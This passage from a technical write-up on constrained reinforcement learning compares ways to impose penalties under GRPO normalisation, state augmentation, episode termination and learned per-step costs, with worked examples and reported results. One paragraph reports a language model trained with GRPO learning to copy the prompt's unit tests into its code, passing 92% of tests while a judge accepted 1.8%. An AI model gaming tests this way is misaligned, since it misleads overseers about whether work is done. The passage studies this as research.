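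Nor does GRPO divide the blame within an answer. If one sentence in a 500-token answer breaks the rule, all 500 tokens get −2.65.

### Why not drop the division?

Normalisation enlarges small penalties as well as shrinking large ones. If seven answers earn 0 and the eighth earns −0.01, the eighth's normalised reward is −2.65, the same as with a penalty of 100. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for language-model agents given a small bonus for making progress. The bonus's coefficient cancels when every attempt in a group fails the task and the bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation also amplifies noise on questions where rewards barely vary.

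The obvious remedy is to skip the division by the group's standard deviation (step 4). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the expected GRPO update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective, and that subtracting the mean without dividing preserves the reward's scale. The size of the penalty M then affects the update again, but a large M also makes the update noisy again.

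There is also a good case for keeping the division by the standard deviation. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that it acts as a separate step size for each question. With rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the curvature of a question's objective, which limits how large a step is safe, is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. The division doubles the update for a question that the model solves half the time (standard deviation 0.5) and increases it tenfold for one that the model solves 1% of the time (standard deviation about 0.1).

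After 300 iterations of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, normalising led not normalising by about 3 percentage points on the easier set and 7 on the harder one. The gap then narrowed but persisted. Ge and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions.

Their convergence proof assumes 0/1 rewards and exact gradients, so it doesn't cover a reward of −100. Still, when the penalty M is large, normalisation stops a single violation from producing an enormous update, whereas plain REINFORCE would need a step size that shrinks as M grows.

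*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the group's standard deviation improved results when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. A language model acting as judge is closer to the noisy case, and a unit test that detects violations is closer to the noise-free one.

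*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. A single extreme reward barely affects either. In the group of eight above, both would be 0.5, so correct answers would score +1 and wrong ones −1 whatever the penalty. This protects the task signal, but with M = 100 the violator would score −201, and a designer would have to cap that score. The method was designed for a different problem, unusually high rewards in small groups.

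### Normalising the reward and the cost separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the division but apply it earlier. They study GRPO with Lagrange multipliers, which adjust the weight on each constraint during training. The usual approach is to combine the reward and the costs into one number and normalise that. They show that each component j then has an effective weight of

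λⱼ · σⱼ / σ_S

where λⱼ is the weight the algorithm chose, σⱼ is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is that of the combined number. Changing one weight changes σ_S, and with it the effective weight of everything else. In the group of eight, the task reward has an effective weight of 0.14 when M = 10 and 0.015 when M = 100, although its nominal weight is 1 in both cases.

Constrained GRPO normalises the reward and each cost separately, then takes a weighted sum. With equal weights of 0.5 in the group of eight, correct answers score +0.69, wrong ones −0.31 and the answer that violates the constraint −1.82. Multiplying the cost by 100 changes none of these scores, but changing the weights does, which restores some control over rare violations. In the shortcut example, a cost weight about 700 times the reward weight would make the average update discourage the shortcut.

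Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. A lone violation in a group of eight still counts for 2.65 units of cost, while each of four violations counts for 1. These units do not average to the violation probability, so the final weights don't measure how much reward the policy would give up to avoid one violation.

They first tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the tiles were lava and the agent had to keep a battery charged. Each constraint had a violation target of 1%. Over five random seeds, separate normalisation gave steadier learning and let violations rise towards the target. The combined version cut both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though its learned weights were small. With fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to keep violations near zero, but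 the agent reached the goal less often than with separate normalisation.

Girgis and colleagues count this as a failure because the combined version ignored the weights and committed fewer violations than it was allowed. A designer with a hard constraint wants near-zero violations, so the drawback is the lower success rate. The experiment therefore supports separate normalisation as a way to control a trade-off, but provides less evidence about eliminating violations.

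The second test trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan car journeys, with targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety with progress and comfort.

| Training method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | In drivable area, real scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes |
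|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| GRPO, reward of 0 after any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 89.7% |
| Multipliers, normalised together | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| PPO with multipliers and a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 98.6% |

The second row's reward is the closest to a hard constraint, and training with it left the model worse overall than before. That reward is the same after one violation as after three, and after a violation it no longer reflects how well the car drove. On real scenes, the multipliers account for most of the improvement over that row, adding 0.131, and normalising separately added another 0.031. On synthetic scenes, normalising separately added more (0.080) than the multipliers (0.055). PPO with a critic avoided collisions more reliably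 than either version of Constrained GRPO. No method reached 99% for staying in the drivable area.

In the third test, language models had to solve school maths problems in as few words as possible, with correctness and format as constraints. Separate normalisation raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% at 3 billion and from 73.1% to 88.7% at 7 billion. The models met their correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training questions, but all three fell short on the test questions.

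### Adding the penalty after normalisation

A penalty keeps its size if the algorithm adds it after group normalisation. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a hybrid vehicle. The task does not involve language, but the scoring is a variant of GRPO. The agent controls the engine for 3,605 steps, and the battery must finish between 54.8% and 55.2% charged.

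Their algorithm compares 48 runs at each time step, using the reward-to-go from that step. It divides the result by the standard deviation at that step, or by a minimum value if the standard deviation is too small, so that tiny differences don't become huge scores. It then subtracts a term that grows with the violation and adds a bonus of 0.5 for feasible runs. The algorithm also applies an ordinary penalty, with an adjustable weight, before normalisation.

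Averaged over the last fifth of training, 75.4% of runs met the battery constraint, compared with 27.4% for PPO with multipliers, but training never sustained the 99% target. The running cost was within 3.7% of the best possible. Under the paper's theorem, violating runs score lower on average than feasible ones if the added term has a large enough weight. Rownak and colleagues kept the weight capped at 0.10 in the experiments because larger weights made training worse. At that value, the theorem's condition typically requires violations more than 20 times the permitted error. Doubling the feasibility bonus to 1, about one standard deviation of the normalised scores, caused the policy to collapse.

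They also varied the cap on the ordinary penalty's weight. With one random seed, feasibility was 39.8% at a cap of 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000. The penalty's size mattered here because it was graded and fairly small. At a weight of 350, finishing one percentage point of charge outside the band adds a penalty of about 4 points, compared with a total running cost of about 234. They attribute the decline at 1,000 to noisier gradients, but that is hard to reconcile with a normalisation that holds the spread of the scores constant, and one seed isn't enough to establish the cause.

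### Several constraints in one instruction

A request to a language model may include several rules at once, such as a word limit, a forbidden word and a fixed closing phrase. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, trained models on 3,000 instructions with one to six such rules. The reward was the share of rules satisfied, so there was no large penalty, but the normalisation still caused three problems:

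- If seven answers satisfy four rules out of five and the eighth satisfies three, the eighth scores −2.65 for one extra mistake.
- A group that satisfies nearly every rule can get the same scores as a group that breaks nearly every rule, because subtracting the mean removes the difference.
- If all the answers satisfy the same number of rules, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

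MDP-GRPO samples answers at different temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are, so that the answers in a group less often all get the same reward. It also mixes in a second score that compares each answer with a fixed standard of satisfying half the rules. For an instruction with C rules and a reward of r, this score is 2√C · (r − 0.5). If every answer in a group satisfies one rule out of four, the second score is −1 for each, while the group-normalised score is 0. The second score amounts to REINFORCE with a fixed baseline, so it restores information about the absolute reward along with some of the noise that GRPO was meant to remove. A smooth cap limits both scores and gives negative scores more weight than positive ones.

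The gains on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, were modest. The share of instructions with every rule satisfied rose from 62.4% with GRPO to 64.1% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 58.5% to 59.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Using only some of the components sometimes worked better, reaching 65.8% and 62.5%. On the harder test set that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues built, even the best version satisfied every rule in only about a third of cases.

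### A worst-case limit on reasoning

*The Weakest Link* aims for a much stricter result. A small student model learns to solve maths problems while staying close to the reasoning of a larger teacher model. Each token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives it. The average surprisal so far must stay below a limit at every point in the answer, so predictable text later can't offset a bad early step. Once an answer crosses the limit, it receives a reward of −n instead of the task reward.

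A running average is stricter early in an answer than late. If the limit is set at the value for a token with probability 1/4, the first token must have at least that probability. By the hundredth token, a long stretch of predictable text can have lowered the average enough for almost any single token to pass. The method therefore stops later text from compensating for an error but still allows earlier text to do so.

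The guarantee of zero violations applies as n grows without bound, but the experiments fixed n at 20. The paper's method uses GRPO's group scoring, and in the group of eight a penalty of 20 already gives the violator a score of −2.64. Raising the penalty to infinity would lower that score by less than 0.01 and erase the remaining gap between correct and wrong answers. A larger n would therefore do little to bring GRPO closer to the policy that the guarantee describes.

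The method assigns blame more precisely than ordinary GRPO. It applies the penalty at the token that crosses the limit, and part of the update needs no sampling because the teacher can score every possible next token at once. The rest of the update still discourages earlier tokens that led towards the violation.

The method matched GRPO's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 34.9% against 34.8%. The share of answers within a common test limit rose from 28.6% to 81.3%. The share with both a correct result and sound reasoning, according to a language-model judge, rose only from 27.5% to 30.0%. Closeness to the teacher is a weak measure of sound reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

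In a programming experiment where the prompt included the unit tests, a model trained with GRPO learned to copy them into its code. It passed the tests on 92.0% of problems, but the judge accepted only 1.8% of its solutions. With the constrained version of GRPO, the model passed 45.6% and the judge accepted 34.2%. A well-chosen soft penalty did about as well, with 50.4% passed and 34.0% accepted.

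Nearly all answers stayed within the limit during training, but fewer did on new questions. Part of the shortfall arose because the best-performing version was trained with a looser limit than the one used to test every version. But even the version trained with the test limit met it in only 87%, 63% and 60% of answers across the three maths settings.

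## Directing the penalty to the steps responsible

*The Weakest Link* applies its penalty at the token that crosses the limit instead of at the end of the answer. Any agent can do the same if the constraint can be checked while the episode runs, and this is the first fix to try. The second is to end the episode at the violation, which requires the same check and some care with the ordinary rewards. If an episode can only be judged acceptable or not after it finishes, the agent has to learn which steps to penalize. This takes many labelled episodes, and the result can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

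### Charging the violation when it happens

In the ten-step example, applying the penalty at step 3 avoids penalizing the later steps but still penalizes steps 1 and 2. Using a critic can prevent that too, provided its input includes everything that affects the penalty.

Many constraints limit a running total, such as money spent or damage done. The policy and the critic then both need the total so far as an input, which is another form of state augmentation. Suppose every "right" still earns 1 point, but now also uses one unit of a budget of four with probability 0.5. A policy whose only input is the step number can guarantee staying within the budget only by going right at no more than four steps, which earns at most 4 points. With the running total as an input, the policy can keep going right until all four units are gone. It then earns about 7.5 points on average and never exceeds the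 budget.

The number of steps left also matters, because two remaining units are plenty for one more step but scarce for eight. In a task without a fixed length, the running total alone may be enough.

### Penalties on the augmented state

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, combine the running total with a penalty that applies only to episodes over the limit. Let c be the cost so far, d the cost of the current step, c_max the limit and λ the penalty weight. At step t the agent receives

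- r, if c + d is within the limit
- r − λ(c + d)/γᵗ, if this step crosses the limit
- r − λd/γᵗ, if an earlier step already crossed it.

Dividing by γᵗ cancels the discounting, so a late violation is penalized as much as an early one. The total penalty for an episode with total cost D is therefore λD if D is over the limit, and zero otherwise.

In the version of the ten-step example that allows at most four rights, with λ = 10, the first four rights add no penalty, the fifth adds 50 points and each later one adds 10. This amounts to a fixed penalty of 40 for breaking the limit plus 10 points for every right beyond it, so one weight sets both a yes-or-no penalty and a graded one. If the limit is zero, only the graded part remains.

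Jiang and colleagues argue that penalising average cost, as multiplier methods usually do, blurs credit assignment. Those methods subtract λ times each episode's cost, even if the episode stays within the limit. If the limit is 4, an episode with a cost of 4 is penalised by 4λ and one with a cost of 5 by 5λ, so the unit of cost that breaks the constraint adds the same penalty as each of the four before it.

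Their worked example has three routes and a limit of 4. Two of the routes earn more but break the limit.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Score if all cost is penalised | Score if only violations are penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second | 8 | 5 | 8 − 5λ | 8 − 5λ |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3λ | 3 |

Every route keeps a probability of at least 0.1 to preserve some exploration. Jiang and colleagues tried one λ after another and found that their penalty produced a safe policy at λ = 1.1, while penalising all cost required λ = 2.6.

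The smaller weight is less of an advantage than it looks, because both methods penalize the unsafe routes by almost the same amount. Those routes earn 5 points more than the safe ones, so either method has to make their penalty more than 5 points larger. At these weights, the differences are 5.5 and 5.2 points. The policy is also safe only in its average cost. It takes the third route 80% of the time, which gives an average cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8), but it breaks the limit in a fifth of its episodes. It earns 4 points, while an even split between safe and unsafe routes would earn 5.5 and still meet the average limit exactly.

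The argument about blurred credit is more convincing in problems where permitted episodes differ in cost. There, penalising all cost pushes the agent to reduce cost even when it is already within the limit. When the limit is zero, every permitted episode has zero cost and the two methods give identical scores. The argument therefore applies to limits above zero, but not to a rule such as "never go right at step 3".

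An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), contains the theorems that matter most for hard constraints. With an infinite λ, the best policy never exceeds the limit. With a finite one, its violation probability is at most α if

λ ≥ (best unconstrained return − best return without violations) / (α · c_max)

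This is essentially the earlier bound for a fixed penalty, with λ · c_max in place of M. A further theorem gives a λ large enough to meet a limit on average cost, but its formula divides by zero if some policy always incurs exactly the permitted cost, as going right four times does.

The experiments applied the penalty to DQN and SAC, two existing algorithms that reuse old experience. Safe DQN relies on the penalty alone. Safe SAC also rules out actions whose predicted future cost would take the total over the limit, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. In a gridworld with pits and a cost limit of 2, Safe DQN and Safe SAC earned similar rewards and met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. One earlier safe-learning method earned more, but its cost was more than twice the limit, and another never met the limit. On two navigation tasks with continuous movement, Safe SAC earned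 the highest reward among the methods that satisfied the constraint. Each result is averaged over five runs, and the tests measured average cost, so they don't show how often single episodes broke the limit.

In the gridworld, penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while 0.001 behaved much like no penalty. But Jiang and colleagues warn that relying on the penalty alone can be slow for on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh episodes. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are all on-policy.

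### The jump at the limit

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) also adds the running cost to the state but uses a simpler penalty. According to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), the agent receives its ordinary reward while it is within the limit and a flat −n at every step afterwards, with n large enough to imitate an infinite penalty. Because the remaining budget is an input, the same trained policy can run with different budgets. But a small breach scores as badly as a large one, so an agent far over the limit gets little indication of how to improve.

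Moghimi and Ávila Pires consider the penalty of Jiang and colleagues better designed, because it grows with the violation, but they criticize it for imposing the whole accumulated cost in a single step. With a limit of 25 and λ = 1, the 25th unit of cost adds no penalty, the 26th adds 26 points and the 27th adds 1. The value function has to fit this jump, but a neural network tends to smooth such jumps and may then understate the danger just below the limit, where accuracy matters most.

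Dividing the penalty by γᵗ makes the fit even harder. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for the same violation is about 150 times larger at step 500 than at the start. A designer can avoid this by skipping the division and choosing a λ that accounts for the discounting.

The jump is also easy to remove. Jiang and colleagues give a second version of their rule that penalizes only the excess over the limit, so the 26th unit adds 1 point to the penalty, like every later one. But a small enough violation then goes almost unpenalized, as it does under any purely graded penalty. A hard constraint inherently has a jump, so any reward that represents it faithfully also puts a jump in the values the critic must learn. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared their method with Sauté RL but not with Jiang and colleagues' method.

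The UCP agent uses one critic to predict the range of possible future rewards and another to predict the range of possible future costs. Its policy is penalized for the expected amount by which the total cost will exceed the budget, scaled by a multiplier. Several variants were trained on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, with a budget of 25.

| Sees running cost | What the agent pays for | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
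|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | All cost | One | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | All cost | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Cost above the budget | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes | All cost | A range | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Yes | Cost above the budget | A range | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

The first two rows show that adding the running cost to the input did not improve safety by itself. Violations became rare only when the penalty also depended on the budget. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents penalized for all cost only had to keep their average below 25, and they did. Still, someone who adds a running total to the input but keeps an average-cost penalty should not expect fewer violations.

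The full method, in the last row, matched or beat existing methods on all 22 benchmark tasks, though part of this advantage may come from its more detailed critics. Two findings also apply to simpler penalties. The running cost should be a plain sum, since a version that adjusted it for discounting did much worse. An agent with several constraints can also keep a separate total for each. On a harder version of the driving task, separate totals gave a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, compared with a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for a single combined total.

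### Ending the episode at the violation

The designer can end the episode when a violation occurs, instead of applying a penalty and letting the episode continue. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as an early-terminated problem, which is the same as the original until the cost exceeds its limit. The agent then moves to an end state that it cannot leave and receives a termination reward, r_e.

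They prove that if the environment is deterministic, the episode length is fixed and r_e is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the constrained problem. A policy that satisfies the constraint never ends the episode early, so it earns the same return in both problems. Any other policy earns its rewards up to the violation plus r_e, and a sufficiently low r_e makes that total lower than the best feasible return.

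In the ten-step example, ending the episode at step 3 works even with r_e = 0. An agent that goes right at the first three steps earns 3 points and stops, while the best feasible policy earns 9. The lost future reward acts as the penalty, so there is no M to choose. This deterrent weakens towards the end of an episode, when little future reward remains. If the forbidden step were step 10, a violating agent could earn all 10 points, and r_e would have to be below −1 to deter the violation.

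Termination also makes the updates less noisy. At the start of training, going right at step 3 gains 1 point and forfeits 3.5 on average, so the policy learns to avoid it. With reward-to-go and no baseline, the standard error of the gradient estimate falls to the size of the true gradient after 53 episodes for step 1 and 39 for step 7. With a penalty of 100 at the end of the episode instead, this takes 17,909 episodes for step 1 and 19,219 for step 7. Most of the reduction at step 1 comes from the loss being small, since a fixed penalty of 2 takes only 73 episodes there.

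Sun and colleagues point out that termination also keeps the agent from spending time exploring states it should never enter. For deterministic problems, they derive a bound that compares the worst-case reward lost while learning with and without termination. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden, the loss without termination is at least 1.6 times as large.

The method's weakness is limited state visitation, because an agent that keeps failing early rarely reaches later states. If every step of the ten-step example had a forbidden action and an untrained agent chose it half the time, only 1 episode in 512 would reach step 10. Sun and colleagues show the same effect in a maze bordered by lava, where a random agent rarely gets far from its starting point.

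Their remedy is a recurrent network that summarises the agent's recent experience, which they expect to generalise better to unfamiliar states. In the maze, the method reached the goal in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, reached it in 2 of 10 on each, and two constrained-learning methods reached it in at most 4 on the easy layout and 1 on the hard one. The recurrent network helped a great deal when every episode began at the centre of the maze. Starting episodes from many different places, if the simulator allows it, addresses the problem of unfamiliar states more directly.

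In three simulated walking tasks, both TD3 and the recurrent version learned to walk only when falling ended the episode. In another experiment, on a car task with a cost budget of 50, Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first unit of cost, as if the budget were zero. The agent earned more reward at lower cost than one that received its remaining budget and time as inputs. A stricter rule can therefore be easier to learn than the real one, but a zero budget fails if the task cannot be done without incurring cost.

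### When ending early becomes attractive

Ending an episode when the agent violates a constraint can backfire if ordinary rewards are negative, because the agent may violate the constraint to stop losing points. Many tasks have negative rewards, such as a deduction for energy use or for every second that passes.

If we subtract 2 from every reward in the ten-step example, going right earns a reward of −1 and going left earns −2. When the episode length is fixed, this doesn't change how policies rank, and the best feasible policy is still to go left only at step 3, for a total of −11. But if a violation ends the episode and r_e = 0, an agent that goes right three times scores −3, so breaking the constraint becomes the best policy. It is also the easiest to learn, because an untrained agent that goes right at step 3 avoids an average of 10.5 points of later losses.

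One fix is to lower r_e until stopping is worse than continuing, which here means below −8. The size of the penalty then matters again, and the earlier procedure for choosing M applies. The other fix is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative. This is safe when all permitted episodes have the same length. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, it can remove the incentive to finish quickly, and too large a constant rewards the agent for delaying.

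### Cutting future reward by degrees

A robot with dozens of joint limits will violate at least one of them almost constantly when it starts to learn. If every violation ended the episode, the robot would earn almost no reward. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) instead cuts the robot's future reward by a fraction δ that grows with the violation. The name comes from reading δ as the probability that the episode ends. The simulation keeps running, so the robot can experience states beyond the limit and learn to recover from them.

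For each constraint, δ is

p_max · (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

with the fraction capped at 1. The algorithm keeps the denominator up to date as a moving average over batches, so the signal stays useful as violations shrink. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts. PPO needs two changes. The program multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and replaces the yes-or-no marker for the end of an episode with δ.

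Suppose a joint may apply a torque of at most 3 newton metres, the largest recent excess is 1 newton metre, and p_max is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 newton metres gives δ = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of the reward it would have received from that step onward. If it stays at that torque for ten steps, it keeps about 26% of its later reward.

The value of p_max determines whether violating a constraint can raise the expected return. In the ten-step example, going right at step 3 puts that step's point and the next seven at risk. Once the policy goes right at every other step, avoiding the violation gives a higher expected return only if δ exceeds 1/8. An untrained agent expects fewer points from the later steps, so its threshold is higher, at about 0.22. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for constraints that the robot must never violate, such as those against hitting its knees or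 body on something. For the others, including those on torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The method assumes that rewards are not negative, for the same reason that ordinary termination does.

They trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms. The results below are for walking on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four seeds.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
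|---|---|---|
| Full termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with p_max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty method with separate cost critics | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The first row imitates the approach of Sun and colleagues without their recurrent network, so it does not test their complete method. It does confirm that strict termination can prevent learning altogether when an untrained agent always violates the constraint.

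On an obstacle course with the real robot, CaT succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. These violation rates are low for a limit that protects the motors from gradual damage, but they would be too high for a limit that the robot must never exceed.

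Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the formula when they applied it to space debris. Their simulated spacecraft approaches a tumbling object, grips it between two arms and stops its rotation. A base speed that is sensible during the approach is far too high during the grip. If one strict speed limit applies throughout, the largest excess, which is the formula's denominator, comes from the approach. If that excess reaches 0.5, an excess of 0.01 during the grip produces a δ of only 2% of p_max, so the constraint has almost no effect in the phase that needs the most precision.

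They split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a strict one that applies only near contact, each with its own denominator. The finished policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 randomised trials, where success required breaking no critical constraint. In ablation tests, a single limit failed as they had predicted. A designer can check for this problem by plotting δ separately for each phase of the task.

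The controller, rather than the reward, guards against one unwanted behaviour. The arms might have learned to grab the target from a distance and pull it in, so the controller scales down all arm movement until the spacecraft is close to it.

### Learning which steps to charge

Sometimes nobody can write down a cost for each step. A person watching a recorded drive may be able to say whether it was acceptable without being able to give a formula for how long a car may leave its lane. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, turn such verdicts into a cost for each step. Their method repeats the following cycle:

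1. The agent collects episodes, and a person or program labels some of them as "not yet violated" or "violated". A label can apply to a whole episode or to its first part.
2. A recurrent network reads each labelled episode and gives every step a factor between 0 and 1.
3. The product of these factors is the predicted probability that the episode has not yet violated the constraint. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the labels.
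4. Each step receives a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its factor. A factor of 1 costs nothing, and a factor of 0.5 costs about 0.69.
5. A standard constrained method, here PPO with a multiplier, trains the policy to keep the total cost low. The new policy then collects more episodes.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the form that reinforcement learning needs. The algorithm selects episodes for labelling where the network's estimate of the total cost is most uncertain. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's learned running summary of the episode, which is a form of state augmentation.

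The ten-step example shows how training distinguishes the steps responsible for a violation from the others. The untrained agent produces 100 episodes, 50 of which violate the constraint. Every factor starts at 0.933, so the predicted probability of acceptance is 0.5 for every episode. Each accepted episode then pushes the logarithms of its ten factors up by one unit, and each rejected episode pushes its ten down by one unit.

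| Action | Accepted episodes | Rejected episodes | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at step 3 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Left at step 3 | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| Right at step 7 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Left at step 7 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In a random sample, the net push at step 7 would typically differ from zero by about 7, which is small compared with 50. As the fit improves, the network predicts the rejected episodes correctly and their pushes shrink, while the accepted episodes keep moving the factors for actions that don't cause rejection towards 1. Eventually only "right" at step 3 is penalized. The penalty is 7 because the algorithm clips the logarithm at −7 for numerical stability.

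The designer sets the share of episodes that must be acceptable, which was 90% in the main experiments. This becomes a limit of −log 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average total cost. If each violation costs 7, the agent may break the rule in only 1.5% of episodes. The method is much stricter here than the 10% suggests because it limits the average logarithm of the probability, which is never more than the logarithm of the average. A designer cannot require 100%, because the limit would then be zero and the network's costs are always slightly positive.

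Someone who prefers a fixed penalty can subtract a multiple of the learned cost from the reward at each step. The rest of the method stays the same.

### How well the learned costs work

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks where a hidden rule allowed at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. Over eight seeds, TraCeS averaged fewer than 25 unsafe steps per episode on every task. A simpler method that learned a cost and a threshold separately exceeded the limit on seven tasks, and PPO with a multiplier, which was given the true cost, exceeded it on five.

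These are averages, and some are close to the limit. On one task the average was 24.7, so an episode only slightly above average would exceed the limit.

The frequent labels also made violations much easier to locate than one label per episode would have. The experimenters labelled the longer tasks every 20 steps and the shorter ones every 5, so a 1,000-step episode could have 50 labels. The network had also trained on existing labelled data before the agent began to learn. Without that training, the average still stayed below 25 on the four tasks tested, but rewards were lower.

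Using fewer labels had a similar effect. The main runs used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task. With 1,000, the averages stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks, but one walking robot's reward fell by a quarter. Choosing those 1,000 at random instead of by uncertainty put two tasks over the limit. When Low and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the network was much less accurate at first, but they report that the final policies still satisfied the constraint and earned good rewards. In a small test with a human judge, TraCeS avoided falls more often than the two comparison methods, using 100 labelled episodes per seed.

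One of those was RLSF, which Chirra and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also learns costs from verdicts on episodes, but it must be given the threshold. On the eight tasks where Low and colleagues could run both methods, RLSF earned less reward than TraCeS on six and exceeded the limit on one. On five of the eight, though, RLSF averaged fewer than 6 unsafe steps, while TraCeS averaged between 16 and 24. For a hard constraint, fewer unsafe steps may matter more than the extra reward.

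Return decomposition works from an episode's numeric return rather than a label for whether the episode violated the constraint. RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, spreads a delayed return over the steps of an episode according to how much each step changes the predicted total. With M = 100 in the ten-step example, the expected penalty before step 3 is 50. Going right raises it to 100 and going left lowers it to 0, so step 3 receives −50 or +50 and the other steps receive nothing. This suits a designer who already subtracts M · V and only wants to move the penalty to the steps responsible.

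RUDDER's predictions can rise or fall, whereas TraCeS assumes that a violation cannot be undone. That assumption holds for a collision or a count of unsafe steps, but not for the hybrid vehicle whose battery charge had to finish within a narrow band, because a charge that is too low halfway through can recover. TraCeS could not represent that recovery, since multiplying a probability by a factor of at most 1 never raises it.

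Low and colleagues suggest adding short notes on what went wrong, which a system could use to assign costs more precisely. A note such as "too fast before the bend" gives a moment and a cause, unlike the bare label "rejected". The system would still have to match the words to the right steps, and the writer could be mistaken about the cause.

### Telling episodes apart is not finding the cause

The network in TraCeS learns which steps distinguish rejected episodes from accepted ones. A step can do that without having caused the violation.

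Suppose that in every labelled episode the agent made the same choice at steps 3 and 4. The labels then can't show whether step 3, step 4 or both were at fault. If the factors start equal, the network divides the penalty evenly between the two steps, and the policy gives up a harmless point at step 4. More episodes of the same kind would not help, because separating the two steps requires episodes in which the choices differ, or a label given between the steps.

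The drone that climbs too fast and brakes too late is a harder case. Hard braking just below the ceiling occurs mostly in episodes that end in a violation, so the network may assign a penalty to it. A policy that learned from this penalty might brake less when it most needs to brake. Labels during the flight would remove the penalty from the braking, since the drone has not yet crossed the ceiling, but they would move it to the moment of crossing. The critic would then have to trace it back to the throttle, as with any penalty applied at the step of the violation.

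The same thing happens with the limit of 25 unsafe steps. Low and colleagues show that the learned cost is low on truly safe steps and tends to peak where the count crosses the limit. This matches the labels well, but the 26th unsafe step did no more harm than the first, and the agent could have prevented the violation by avoiding any one of the 26.

Low and colleagues describe the costs as substitutes that are useful for control, and do not claim to recover the true costs. A designer can test a cost that looks wrong in a simulator by returning to that step, changing only the action taken there, and running the rest of the episode many times. If the violation rate stays the same, the step was not responsible for the violation.

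## How penalised training gets stuck at local optima

Training can settle on a poor policy even when the penalty falls on the right steps. That policy is often safe but nearly useless, because the agent has learned to avoid everything near the constraint limit, including the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Penalised training may be stuck at a local optimum, where every small change to the policy lowers the expected penalised return although a better policy exists further away. It may instead be on a plateau, where the gradient points towards the better policy but is too small to change the policy much. More training or larger steps can get a run off a plateau but not out of a local optimum, where even an exact gradient doesn't point towards the better policy.

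### A local optimum: two turns that only pay together

Suppose a delivery robot can stay on the main road or make a detour to a better customer. The detour requires a turn at each of two junctions. Making both turns earns 10 points, and making neither earns 1. Making only one takes the robot into a closed area, which violates the constraint and incurs a penalty of M points. The robot makes each turn with probability q, and its state at the second junction doesn't record what it did at the first.

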